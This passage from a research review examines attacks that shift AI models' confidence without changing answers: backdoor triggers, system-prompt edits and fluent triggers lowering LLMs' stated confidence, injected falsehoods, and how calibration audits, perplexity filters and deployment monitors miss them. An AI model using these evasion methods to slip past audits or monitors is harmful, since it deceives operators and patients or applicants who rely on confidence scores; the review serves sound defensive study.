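The accuracy figures show that the attack changed some final outputs, although Zeng and colleagues write that it doesn't affect them. On Mistral-7B, at least 11 answers in 100 must have changed. The damage depended on the trigger, and rewriting the prompt in Shakespearean style lowered the same model's accuracy by only 0.2 points. On medical questions, Qwen2-7B's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 49.0%. As with images, it is hard to lower confidence this far without changing the answer.

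Three defences were tested on Mistral-7B. After further training on 2,000 clean questions, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Clean questions don't contain the trigger, so training on them offers little opportunity to correct its effect. Filtering out words that make a prompt read unnaturally left the success rate at 98%. Removing the 20% of the model's parameters closest to zero lowered it to 76.8%. Any rise in uncertainty counts as a success, so a defence could have removed most of the effect without lowering these figures.

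### Calibration checks that lack the attacked cases

Calibration error is the obvious measure for catching a confidence attack, but it doesn't always reveal one. It rose sharply under the federated overconfidence attack on both sets of photographs, but on MNIST the milder settings left it lower than honest training did. A backdoor is harder to catch this way because the check uses ordinary questions, on which the model is supposed to behave normally. If the backdoor changes neither the answers nor the confidences on the test data, accuracy and calibration error both stay the same.

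It is less certain whether the backdoored models would have passed such a check, because Zeng and colleagues report accuracy on clean questions but not calibration error. They also trained the models to reproduce the models' own earlier answers as if those were certainly right, which may have made the models more confident on clean questions too.

The closest later work, *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), considers a different attacker, a lender who wants to turn away certain people without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to be unsure about that group, then sends them into a discouraging review process. Accuracy stays the same, so an audit of accuracy does not detect the change. *Confidential Guardian* proves that a neural network can be modified to shift its scores by a chosen amount inside a chosen region of inputs while leaving every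 output outside that region unchanged.

In one test, the attack lowered confidence on pictures of willows, which make up 1% of CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell only from 83.98% to 83.92%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.066 to 0.182. The proposed remedy is a calibration audit on reference data, with a cryptographic proof that the audited model produced the confidences.

Most of that rise can't have come from the willows because, as shown earlier, altering 1% of the answers can change the ECE by at most 0.02. Unless the test set contained extra willows, the training must also have disturbed confidence on other pictures. An attack that disturbed fewer other pictures would be harder to detect. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03, because no real model is perfectly calibrated. In their tests on loan and income data, the attacked models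 had ECEs of 0.029 and 0.023, so both would pass at a limit of 0.03.

Their audit therefore checks each confidence bin separately. In the bin where the willows ended up, the gap between accuracy and confidence was 0.58. A small group with a large error is visible there even when the overall average hides it.

This check works only if the reference data include the targeted cases. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of those cases from the reference data, the attack became steadily harder to detect. Once they had removed all of them, the check showed only slight underconfidence, probably because the training had also affected similar cases.

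A lender's records could easily have such a gap. In the loan test, the attack targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. The 2012 loan files discussed earlier contain no loans issued to anyone with a score below 660. An auditor who built a reference set from those files would have no outcomes for the targeted group, so they couldn't measure the model's calibration on it.

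A secret trigger is designed to be absent from ordinary questions, so an auditor can collect millions of representative questions without including one that contains it.

Good calibration on clean inputs is also little evidence of how a model will handle inputs that an attacker has altered after training. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested Jev 1.13, a model that returns a probability for each possible action, on pages with planted misinformation. Its accuracy fell from 94.79% to 36.81% when the pages contained a false conclusion, but its mean confidence was still 83.37%. An accuracy check on the same pages would catch this attack because it changes the model's answers, but a calibration check on clean pages would miss it.

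An auditor who can't guess the trigger might look for it in the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* argues that the parameters changed by fine-tuning can reveal the trigger. The backdoor in its example changes the model's answers, however, and one that only flattens probabilities may leave a different trace.

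## Language models: does the answer stay when the confidence moves?

Zeng and colleagues' backdoor worked on a language model's probabilities. When Obadinma and Zhu attacked verbal confidence instead, many answers changed as well, even though verbal confidence should be easier to attack without changing answers, because a written percentage can fall to any level while the answer letter beside it stays the same.

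### How closely the answer and the percentage are linked

One of their measurements shows how far verbal confidence can drift from the model's probabilities. They compared the verbal confidence of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with a confidence computed from its token probabilities. On true-or-false questions, the first averaged 43%, which is lower than a softmax confidence can go with two options, and the second averaged 92%. Obadinma and Zhu then added typing errors to the questions to push the written percentage down. It fell to 20%, while the confidence from the token probabilities rose to 96%. (By then, most of the answers had changed too.)

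Other work suggests that a model's answer and its confidence usually move together. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) describes an attack that lowers a model's stated confidence in order to reach a wrong answer. The attack swaps words for synonyms and keeps each swap that makes the model less sure, until the answer flips. This works because low stated confidence tends to mean that a flip is near, much as a low top probability does in a classifier. The way the attack measures confidence also strengthens the link. It asks the model for up to 20 guesses, each with a confidence level from "lowest" to "highest", and combines them into one score per class. The class with the highest score is the answer, so answer and confidence again come from the same list of numbers.

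Chen, Tang and Chen (2025), in *Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs*, also use stated confidence to guide attacks on answers. They found that stated confidence varied considerably with the wording of the prompt even when the predictions stayed the same. But an attacker who lowers the confidence may well change the answer too.

With free-form answers, it can be hard to tell whether two answers are the same. "McClintock" and "Barbara McClintock" are different strings but name the same person. Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*, count a reply as correct if it contains the expected answer, so "Beijing, China" passes for "Beijing". The same rule would accept "It isn't Beijing". Hedged replies are even harder to compare. If a model first writes "Rome" and later "probably Rome, possibly Milan", its confidence has dropped, but people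 could disagree about whether its answer has changed. Obadinma and Zhu avoided this problem by using only multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

### Lowering a written percentage

They ran their full set of attacks on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, and a smaller set on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The questions came from three collections, with 200 drawn from each: medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA). They obtained the confidence in four ways:

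- Direct: the model writes only a letter and a percentage.
- Step by step: the model reasons first, then writes the letter and the percentage.
- Multi-step: the model gives a percentage for every step, and the confidence is the geometric mean of them all.
- Self-consistency: the model answers three times with some randomness. The most common letter is the answer, and the average percentage is the confidence.

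Each attack edits some text, asks the question again and keeps the edit if the confidence percentage fell. The edited text must score at least 80% on an automatic measure of how close its meaning is to the original. The attacker can edit the question, the system prompt (the standing instructions that an application gives the model) or a worked example in the prompt. Users normally don't see the system prompt or the worked examples.

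The table gives averages over Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. The rows for system prompts and worked examples cover only the direct and step-by-step methods.

| Edited text | Type of edit | Average drop in confidence, points | Questions with lower confidence | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Synonyms | 5.8 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Question | Random word edits | 7.6 | 42.5% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
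| System prompt | Synonyms | 5.9 | 24.3% | 21.8% | 30.4% |
| System prompt | Random word edits | 11.2 | 43.0% | 46.0% | 68.3% |
| Worked example | Synonyms | 4.5 | 27.0% | 27.3% | 43.0% |
| Worked example | Random word edits | 9.0 | 43.3% | 54.6% | 80.2% |

Random word edits, which replace, swap or delete words, changed right answers about as often as they lowered confidence. Typing errors in the question were worse. On Llama-3-8B, they lowered confidence on 38% of questions and changed 56% of the right answers.

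The larger models kept more of their answers. Random word edits to the question changed 57% of Llama-3-8B's right answers and 27% of Llama-3-70B's. For GPT-4o the figure was 25%, though its confidence fell on 47% of the questions. (The paper's summary table has two of the GPT-4o rows the wrong way round. These figures follow its full results.)

These rates partly reflect the study's design. Obadinma and Zhu wanted to know how often an attack on confidence also produces wrong answers, so they didn't require answers to stay the same. The attack stopped as soon as the answer changed, which they counted as a success. In those cases, the drop in confidence is hard to interpret. If the model first writes "B, 90%" and later "C, 70%", the percentages refer to different answers.

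Some changed answers may not be mistakes either. Deleting "night" from a question about the causes of night blindness leaves a different question, which may have a different right answer.

### How many answers the flip rates cover

The flip rates are shares of all answers that were right before the attack, including those whose confidence never fell. The number of initially right answers varies widely. The published percentages imply that Llama-3-8B got 126 of the 200 TruthfulQA questions right with the direct method, 91 with the multi-step method and seven with the step-by-step method.

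Random guessing among four options would get about 50 right, so ignorance alone probably doesn't explain a score of seven. Obadinma and Zhu extracted answers automatically and recorded a reply without a readable answer as "none of the above", which may explain part of the low score. They report that typing errors changed 100% of the right answers in this test, which means seven answers.

Their averages give those seven answers the same weight as 144 answers in another test. Llama-3-8B's right answers across the three question sets total 854, leaving out self-consistency because its starting answers vary from run to run. Random word edits changed 381 of these answers, or 45%, compared with 52% when each test counts equally. Synonyms changed 24%, compared with 23%. The small test inflates the highest rates, but even the pooled rates are far too high for these attacks to count as answer-preserving.

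In some tests, accuracy must also have fallen. With the direct method on TruthfulQA, random word edits changed 72 of Llama-3-8B's 126 right answers and 51 of its 74 wrong ones. Even if all 51 had become right, accuracy would have dropped from 63% to 52.5%, which anyone checking the answers against a key would have noticed.

### Random words as a control

Obadinma and Zhu also looked for what they call a trigger, a single piece of text that lowers confidence on any question when added to the system prompt. One kind is a string of 20 unconnected words, selected by trial and error over many generations. The other is a fluent paragraph that urges the model to be cautious and convey doubt. As a control, they added 20 random words from a list of terms related to uncertainty.

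| Added text | Llama-3-8B: drop in confidence, points | Llama-3-8B: right answers changed | GPT-3.5: drop in confidence, points | GPT-3.5: right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.3 | 45.2% | 0.8 | 5.9% |
| Selected words | 10.3 | 55.9% | 1.6 | 6.9% |
| Fluent paragraph | 3.4 | 7.2% | 6.7 | 6.5% |

The random words barely moved Llama-3-8B's average confidence but changed almost half of its right answers. Most of the flips with the selected words therefore probably come from having gibberish in the prompt, not from the attack on confidence. The random words also changed Llama-3-8B's confidence on 58% of the questions, sometimes upwards, which the average doesn't show. GPT-3.5 was much less sensitive.

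The fluent paragraph comes closest to the stealthy attack that Galil and El-Yaniv had in mind. With the direct method on TruthfulQA, it lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by 9.0 points on average. It changed two of the 128 right answers and 24 of the 72 wrong ones, so accuracy can't have fallen by more than one percentage point and may have risen. Someone monitoring only accuracy would have had no reason to raise an alarm, although 26 of the 200 answers had changed.

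The control doesn't show what happens when the same prompt is run again. This hardly matters for three of the four methods, because Obadinma and Zhu set the models to always pick the most likely next token, so repeated runs give nearly the same reply. The fourth method, self-consistency, depends on random sampling. Before any attack, Llama-3-8B's average confidence on StrategyQA ranged from 87.4% to 89.9% across four runs with self-consistency, while with each of the other methods it was the same in every run.

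Such noise helps an attack that keeps the lowest confidence it finds. Suppose a model's stated confidence on one question varies randomly with a standard deviation of five points. The lowest of ten readings will be about eight points below the average, even if none of the edits did anything. This may help explain why random word edits lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence on 67% of the medical questions with self-consistency but on only 29% with a single step-by-step reply. The obvious control is to ask the original question equally often and keep the lowest reading, but Obadinma and Zhu don't report one.

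### When the attacker has to keep the letter

In an appendix, they repeated the random word edits under a stricter rule, rejecting every edit that changed the original answer. The table compares the average drop in confidence, in percentage points, with and without this rule.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, answers free to change | Llama-3-8B, same answers | GPT-3.5, answers free to change | GPT-3.5, same answers |
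|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 9.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Step by step | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Multi-step | 13.7 | 14.2 | 13.1 | 13.6 |
| Self-consistency | 11.5 | 9.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

The rule weakened the attack only slightly. Averaged over both models, confidence dropped by 7.1 points with the rule and 7.6 without it. In some rows the stricter attack did slightly better, probably because the original version stopped at the first changed answer while the stricter one could continue. An attack can therefore lower verbal confidence without changing the answer, and the many changed answers in the main results were mostly an avoidable side effect.

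Another appendix seems to contradict this, but the two figures it gives cover different sets of questions. It reports that confidence fell mainly where the answer changed, with a drop of 0.2 points for unchanged answers in one test against 19.3 overall. The 19.3 is an average over only the questions where confidence fell. The 0.2 must also include the many questions where confidence didn't move, because the prompt asks for percentages in the style of "80%", so a real drop will usually be at least one point. The comparable overall figure is 1.4, so confidence still fell more where answers changed, but by much less than the 19.3 suggests.

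Most of these drops are modest. The largest came from adding a request for a low confidence score to the question. With GPT-3.5, this lowered confidence by 44 to 63 points, depending on the method, and changed between 5% and 15% of the right answers. Anyone who read the prompt would see the request, though, which makes this manipulation easier to spot than the others.

Comparing confidence with correctness wouldn't reliably have exposed these attacks either. Obadinma and Zhu measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B before and after attacks on the question. The ECE fell in 22 of 48 tests because the models started out overconfident, so lowering their confidence often brought it closer to their accuracy.

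Two of the 2026 works described earlier held the answer completely fixed, but Kim and Kang's involved no attacker, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked their models through images, where an attacker can adjust each pixel by a tiny amount. Changing a word is a much coarser step.

The language models that Obadinma and Zhu attacked all date from 2024 or earlier, so the flip rates they found may not hold for the models in use at the end of 2026. If newer models change their answers less often under attack, as Llama-3-70B did compared with a smaller model in its family, an attack on their verbal confidence could leave fewer changed answers to notice.

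### Text filters and rewritten prompts

Detectors for text can look for unnatural wording. A common measure is perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Bigr)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish has a high perplexity because its tokens are hard to predict.

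Obadinma and Zhu used Llama-3-8B to filter out system prompts with high perplexity. For each test, they set the threshold high enough that the filter flagged no ordinary prompts. The filter caught 96% of prompts with the selected words but only 26% of those with the fluent paragraph. These figures are averages over nine combinations of question set and method, and count only cases in which the trigger had lowered confidence. Obadinma and Zhu don't report the perplexities, so it isn't clear how close the fluent paragraph came to ordinary text.

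Other filters did no better against the fluent paragraph. A commercial-style toolkit that scans for gibberish caught 22% on average and nothing in five of the nine combinations. Its scanner for malicious instructions found none of the triggers. GPT-4, asked to look for gibberish or attempts to lower confidence, caught 7% of the attacked prompts for GPT-3.5 and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones.

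The filters responded to fluency. The researchers didn't test them on equally fluent text designed to cause wrong answers, so these results don't show that attacks on confidence are harder to filter than attacks on answers. They also tested the filters only on triggers, not on questions with a few synonyms or typing errors, which would be hard to tell from what people ordinarily type.

Two further defences change the prompt instead of blocking it. In the first, GPT-3.5 paraphrases the system prompt. The second makes five copies of it, randomly replaces 10% of the characters in each, and takes the most common answer and the average confidence. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's confidence fell below its normal level, averaged over the same nine combinations.

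| Defence | Clean prompt, points | Prompt with fluent trigger, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.7 |
| Paraphrase | 10.1 | 12.6 |
| Randomised copies | 4.1 | 7.5 |

The paraphrasing defence lowered confidence on clean prompts by more than the attack did with no defence in place. This is less surprising given the earlier result that edits to the system prompt were themselves an effective attack. Randomised copies barely changed results on attacked prompts and worsened them on clean ones.

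The gap between clean and attacked prompts shrank from 7.7 points to 2.5 with paraphrasing and to 3.4 with randomised copies. An operator who adjusted the confidence threshold to the new normal level might therefore get some protection, but Obadinma and Zhu didn't test this.

On Llama-3-8B, the side effects were more erratic. With the direct method on medical questions, the fluent trigger lowered confidence by 0.9 points without a defence and by 34.5 points with paraphrasing as the defence. On StrategyQA, paraphrasing a clean prompt raised confidence by 24.8 points.

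### Wrong answers with little change in confidence

Galil and El-Yaniv's comparison assumes that an attack on answers is the more conspicuous one. For someone who sees only a language model's verbal confidence, the opposite can be true. Obadinma and Zhu gave their models movie reviews that earlier researchers had altered to make language models misjudge them as positive or negative. GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped from 100% to between 85.5% and 87%, depending on the method, but its average confidence fell by less than five points. Llama-3-8B's confidence moved by at most five points in either direction. (Its accuracy fell by 20 points with the direct method and hardly at all with the others, where it had been close to guessing from the start.)

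These attacks even made GPT-3.5 look better calibrated to an operator who compared only its average confidence with its accuracy. With the multi-step method, its accuracy on the original reviews was 100% and its average confidence 90.3%, a gap of 9.7 percentage points. On the altered reviews, the figures were 86.3% and 85.6%, a gap of 0.7 points.

In a related test, Obadinma and Zhu removed words from questions one at a time, starting with the most important. The answers changed more and more often, but average verbal confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even when most of the question was gone. Verbal confidence therefore depended less than the answers did on whether the question still made sense.

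Token probabilities can give a better warning. Fastowski and colleagues imagined an attacker who intercepts a user's question and adds text to it before it reaches the model. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on factual questions that each model had answered correctly without interference. On average, the models answered wrongly 55% of the time when the attacker added an instruction to do so, 43% when the attacker added a false statement about the subject of the question, and 26% when the false statement was about something unrelated.

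They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. These are the results for four of the models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

| Model | No attack: entropy | Instruction: accuracy, entropy | False fact: accuracy, entropy | Unrelated statement: accuracy, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.34 | 56.7%, 0.84 | 53.6%, 0.37 | 78.5%, 0.51 |
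| Mistral-7B | 0.34 | 46.9%, 0.78 | 42.4%, 0.30 | 74.4%, 0.36 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.19 | 13.1%, 0.51 | 29.8%, 0.23 | 55.0%, 0.29 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.26 | 43.9%, 0.64 | 29.1%, 0.23 | 65.6%, 0.37 |

The instruction to answer wrongly more than doubled the entropy of all four models, probably because a question has only one right answer but many wrong ones to choose from. False facts, which each supply a single wrong answer, barely changed the entropy. Phi-3.5-mini's entropy fell, although the false facts misled it on 71% of the questions.

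Fastowski and colleagues then trained a detector for each model on entropy and two other measures of uncertainty. Its average AUC was 0.948 for the instruction, 0.867 for false facts and 0.890 for unrelated statements. A single detector for all three did worse.

These figures are probably too optimistic for real use. Both the clean and the attacked examples came from questions the model could answer, and a model tends to be fairly certain about those. In practice, users also ask questions the model can't answer, and its uncertainty about those could set off false alarms. The detector also needs token probabilities, which some providers don't release. Fastowski and colleagues expect that attackers may learn to avoid raising the model's uncertainty, and on some of the models they tested, a plausible false fact already doesn't raise it.

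## What operators of deployed systems could notice

Whether operators notice a confidence attack depends on what they monitor. Some attacks change measures that can be tracked without labelled answers, such as the model's average confidence or the length of a review queue. The usual claim that only a calibration check over many labelled answers would reveal an attack is therefore too broad, although few organisations seem to run such checks, which supports part of it.

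### What operators track

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and industry sources, finds that operators mostly monitor performance by comparing predictions with correct labels. The usual measures include accuracy, precision (the share of flagged cases that the model was right to flag) and recall (the share of cases the model should have flagged that it did flag). The review also lists log loss, which, unlike the other three, depends on the model's confidence.

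*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82% had evaluated models for accuracy and 74% for bias. 79% evaluated or monitored models after introducing them, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. Calibration isn't a separate category in these figures, so a hospital that checks it may have counted it under accuracy.

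Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists with an interest in AI. Ten weren't monitoring any AI, mainly because their projects hadn't reached routine use. When nobody monitors a model, an attack on its answers is no easier to notice than an attack on its confidence. The most common monitoring method was to manually compare the AI's results with the radiologists' written reports. The participants named accuracy, sensitivity and specificity as important measures. The paper doesn't report any of them mentioning calibration, although an earlier review it cites lists calibration among five measures of performance.

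According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, American and European regulators stress the importance of monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance.

Many medical models output a risk, and the software raises an alert when the risk exceeds a threshold. An attack that pushes risks across the threshold changes who gets an alert, so it also changes sensitivity and specificity.

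Clinical studies often also report the AUC, which here is the chance that a sick patient gets a higher risk score than a healthy one. The proof that accuracy alarms won't go off doesn't apply to the AUC, because the AUC depends on the scores. An attack that raises every score but keeps the patients in the same order leaves the AUC unchanged, but a maximum miscalibration attack changes the order. Suppose a model classifies 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones correctly. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC is about 0.96. At full strength, the attack moves every correct prediction to the edge of the threshold and every wrong one to full confidence in the wrong answer. A sick patient then outranks a healthy one only if the model classified both correctly, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9. The AUC therefore falls to 0.81, although no answer has changed.

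### How late the labels arrive

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody attacked or retrained them or changed their thresholds. The table shows how long the true outcomes took to arrive and how performance changed between validation, the first six months of use and the period after that. The calibration slope is 1 if the predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 if they are too extreme.

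| System | Delay of outcomes | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, deteriorating patients | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B, sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C, diagnosis from laboratory data | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D, outcomes after a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration slipped within months while the AUC hardly moved. Someone who tracked only the AUC would have noticed the problem late. (System D is a partial exception, because its AUC fell early too.)

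Outcomes can take much longer to arrive than in these four systems, or never arrive. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on three workshops and 87 publications for the American standards agency NIST. It lists the lack of reliable correct answers as a barrier to monitoring, and cites a warning that labels after deployment are often delayed, costly or unavailable. This slows the detection of wrong answers and wrong confidences equally.

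### Watching confidence without labels

When labels are missing, an operator can watch the confidences themselves. One method uses them to estimate accuracy. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe the basic version, which takes the average confidence over $M$ unlabelled cases as the estimate:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i$$

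Here $q_i$ is the model's confidence in answer $i$. Since neural networks tend to be overconfident, the operator first adjusts the confidences on labelled validation data until their average matches the accuracy there. A variant called average thresholded confidence instead finds the threshold at which the share of validation answers with higher confidence equals the accuracy. The share of new answers above that threshold is then the estimated accuracy on the new data.

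An attack that lowers confidence also reduces both estimates. The earlier attack that lowered every confidence by 0.20 would cut the basic estimate from 90% to 70%, although accuracy stayed the same. This would set off a false alarm about accuracy, and an operator who trusts it may withdraw a model whose answers are as good as before.

Operators can detect such an attack quickly because every answer comes with a confidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the confidences have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the attacker lowers confidence by 0.20 on a tenth of the traffic, the mean falls by 0.02. A test with a 5% false alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting this drop with a little over 200 unlabeled answers.

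That calculation assumes that mean confidence is otherwise stable. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) reports that the mean confidence of a model trained on Telegram data fell from 0.788 to 0.758 between January and May without any attack. The mean confidence of a model trained on 2019 Reddit data fell from 0.759 to 0.732 over four years. An operator who allows for drift of this size would miss a fall of 0.02 but still notice one of 0.20.

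The same figures show that the unadjusted average can be a poor estimate of accuracy. The Telegram model's error rate rose from 13.4% to 34.6%, so in May it was right 65.4% of the time, but its mean confidence was 75.8%. Its confidence rose slightly between March and May, even as its errors increased.

An attacker can hide a real decline in accuracy by raising the model's confidence. Suppose operators estimate accuracy from mean confidence, and a new scanner reduces both from 90% to 80%. An attack that adds 0.10 to the mean confidence brings the estimate back to 90%. Li and colleagues improve on the basic method by calibrating each class separately and combining several confidence scores, but all those scores come from the model's outputs, which the attacker manipulates.

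An attack that raises some confidence scores and lowers others can leave their distribution unchanged, so that neither the mean nor any estimate based on the distribution changes.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a monitor that watches for disagreement between models. It is meant to detect changes that worsen performance and ignore those that don't. If performance here means accuracy and the monitor works as intended, it would ignore an attack that changes a model's confidence but none of its answers.

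### Queues, overrides and complaints

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends that hospitals track the number of alerts, how often staff override them, how long users take to respond, and safety events, alongside calibration. A confidence attack would change some of these measurements.

Suppose a system sends every answer with confidence below 0.9 to a reviewer, and normally 200 of every 1,000 answers go to review. If an attack lowers all confidences by 0.20, all 1,000 go to review, and the reviewers will complain. If an attack raises every confidence above 0.9, no answers go to review, which is just as abnormal, but a manager may mistake it for an improvement.

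Some operators would see neither change. Galil and El-Yaniv mention that users often choose the threshold to get the coverage they want. An operator who keeps adjusting the threshold so that 80% of answers pass will always have a queue of the same length. Lowering every confidence equally then doesn't affect which answers pass, because their order stays the same. An attack that changes the order still lets more mistakes through, but the operator can't tell this from the queue.

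Reviewers can also notice that referred answers are right unusually often, because they find out whether each one was right. In the earlier two-way attack, which swapped wrong answers into the confident group and right ones out of it, the share of referred answers that were right rose from 70% to 100%. At the normal rate of 70%, a run of 11 right answers has a probability of only 2%, so a hospital or company that records its reviewers' verdicts could become suspicious within a dozen cases. A lender couldn't, because it never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

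Complaints are a weaker signal. One radiologist told Chow and colleagues that some users never click the feedback button and that those who do tend to report errors. Participants in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Complaints therefore mostly reflect errors that users recognise. An answer-preserving attack adds no errors, but it can let more of the existing ones skip review. In the two-way attack, wrong answers that skip review rise from 40 to 100 per 1,000, so complaints could more than double if users can tell that the answers are wrong.

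### Testing calibration as outcomes arrive

An operator who does get labels could test calibration every week. Repeating an ordinary significance test would cause too many false alarms, because each repetition is another chance to get an extreme result by luck. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) proposes a method that avoids this. It keeps a running score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor, called an e-value, whenever an outcome arrives. If the forecasts are calibrated, the expected factor is at most 1, so the score has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. An operator can therefore check the score as often as they like and keep the false alarm rate to at most 5% by raising an alarm only when the score reaches 20.

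For example, an operator may suspect that answers given at 0.95 are right only 87.5% of the time. Each factor can then be the probability of the outcome under the suspicion divided by its probability under the stated confidence:

- A right answer multiplies the score by 0.875/0.95, or about 0.92.
- A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.125/0.05, or 2.5.

If the suspicion is correct, the score reaches 20 after roughly 80 labelled answers on average. In practice the operator will usually need more, because they don't know the size of the change in advance.

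Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied the method in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*. One of their models produced 175 monthly forecasts of euro-area inflation, each one month ahead. An ordinary test of the whole period found no sign of miscalibration (p = 0.815). The running score stayed near 1 for most of the period, but began to climb sharply in late 2022 and reached about 10 million. The model's forecasts had been too narrow in 2022 and 2023, which is the equivalent of overconfidence, and the whole-period test missed this because the many good years outweighed the bad ones.

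*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) warns that errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. The same type of model had a p-value of 0.97 on American data, although its running score had reached about 10,000 in the 1990s. Its forecasts were too wide at first and too narrow later. An attacker who raises a model's confidence one month and lowers it the next could evade an annual calibration check in the same way.

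Running scores have weaknesses too. The American score fell in the early 2000s although the forecasts were still wrong, because the test's bets were still based on the previous kind of error. For another euro-area model, the whole-period test detected miscalibration (p = 0.004), but the running score was below 1 most of the time. Late outcomes also make the test less sensitive. If $h$ forecasts go out before the first outcome arrives, Grob and colleagues multiply the alarm level by $e \ln h$. For monthly forecasts a year ahead, this raises the level from 20 to about 135.

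A simpler approach is to check calibration on the most recent cases. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* did this for hospital patients with COVID-19, using a window of 2,000 patients that moved forward 500 at a time. When miscalibration passed a threshold, the system updated the model. Under a steady attack, such a system might adapt to the attacked inputs and restore calibration, but it would then be miscalibrated in the opposite direction once the attack stopped.

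### How many labels it takes

The two-way attack lowers the share of right answers among those given at 0.95 from 95% to 87.5%. For a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the number of labelled answers needed from that group is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

where $p_0$ is the normal share and $p_1$ the share under attack. With 0.95 and 0.875, the result is about 90. If the attacker reaches only a tenth of the traffic, the share drops to 94.25%, and the operator needs about 6,900 labels. An operator who labels 100 random answers a day gets about 80 from this group, so the first attack takes just over a day to detect and the second about 12 weeks, plus the delay of the labels.

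Detecting a fall in accuracy of the same size takes a similar number of labels. The operator needs about 150 labels to detect a drop in overall accuracy from 90% to 82.5%, and about 12,800 to detect a drop from 90% to 89.25%.

But an attack on answers may cause a larger drop for the same effort. It is fairer to let both attackers alter the same number of inputs. One attacker makes a right answer wrong with each altered input, and the other carries out the two-way confidence attack. The table shows how many randomly chosen answers the operator has to label. For the confidence attack, the operator looks only at answers given at 0.95.

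| Inputs altered per 1,000 | Confidence attack | Attack on answers |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 110 | 60 |
| 12 | 8,600 | 5,100 |

An operator needs more labels to detect the confidence attack than the answer attack, but fewer than twice as many, so the attacker's advantage is modest. The advantage is much larger if the operator never sorts the labelled answers by confidence, because then they can't detect the attack however many labels they collect.

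A detected change doesn't always lead to action. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* points out that a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter clinically. An operator who finds a drop of 0.75 percentage points after 12 weeks might reasonably leave the model alone. But if the attack is concentrated on one type of patient or loan, the drop within that group is larger, and checking that group separately takes far fewer labels.

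### Why real attacks might go unreported

Every confidence attack described so far took place in an experiment. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried one on a deployed system, because several things have to happen before the public hears of an attack.

To notice an attack, an operator has to measure something it changes and then recognise the change as an attack. The second step is difficult because models can lose calibration without being attacked. All four of Kopanitsa's systems did, and missing inputs and late data accompanied the loss. An operator who saw the same decline under attack would probably look for a fault in the data first.

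Finally, the operator has to report the attack. Participants in the workshops described by Rao and colleagues said that organisations have little incentive to report incidents, and some didn't know where to report a model's behaviour rather than an ordinary security flaw. They also said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A confidence attack makes a poor news story because it may not produce any new wrong answers to show.

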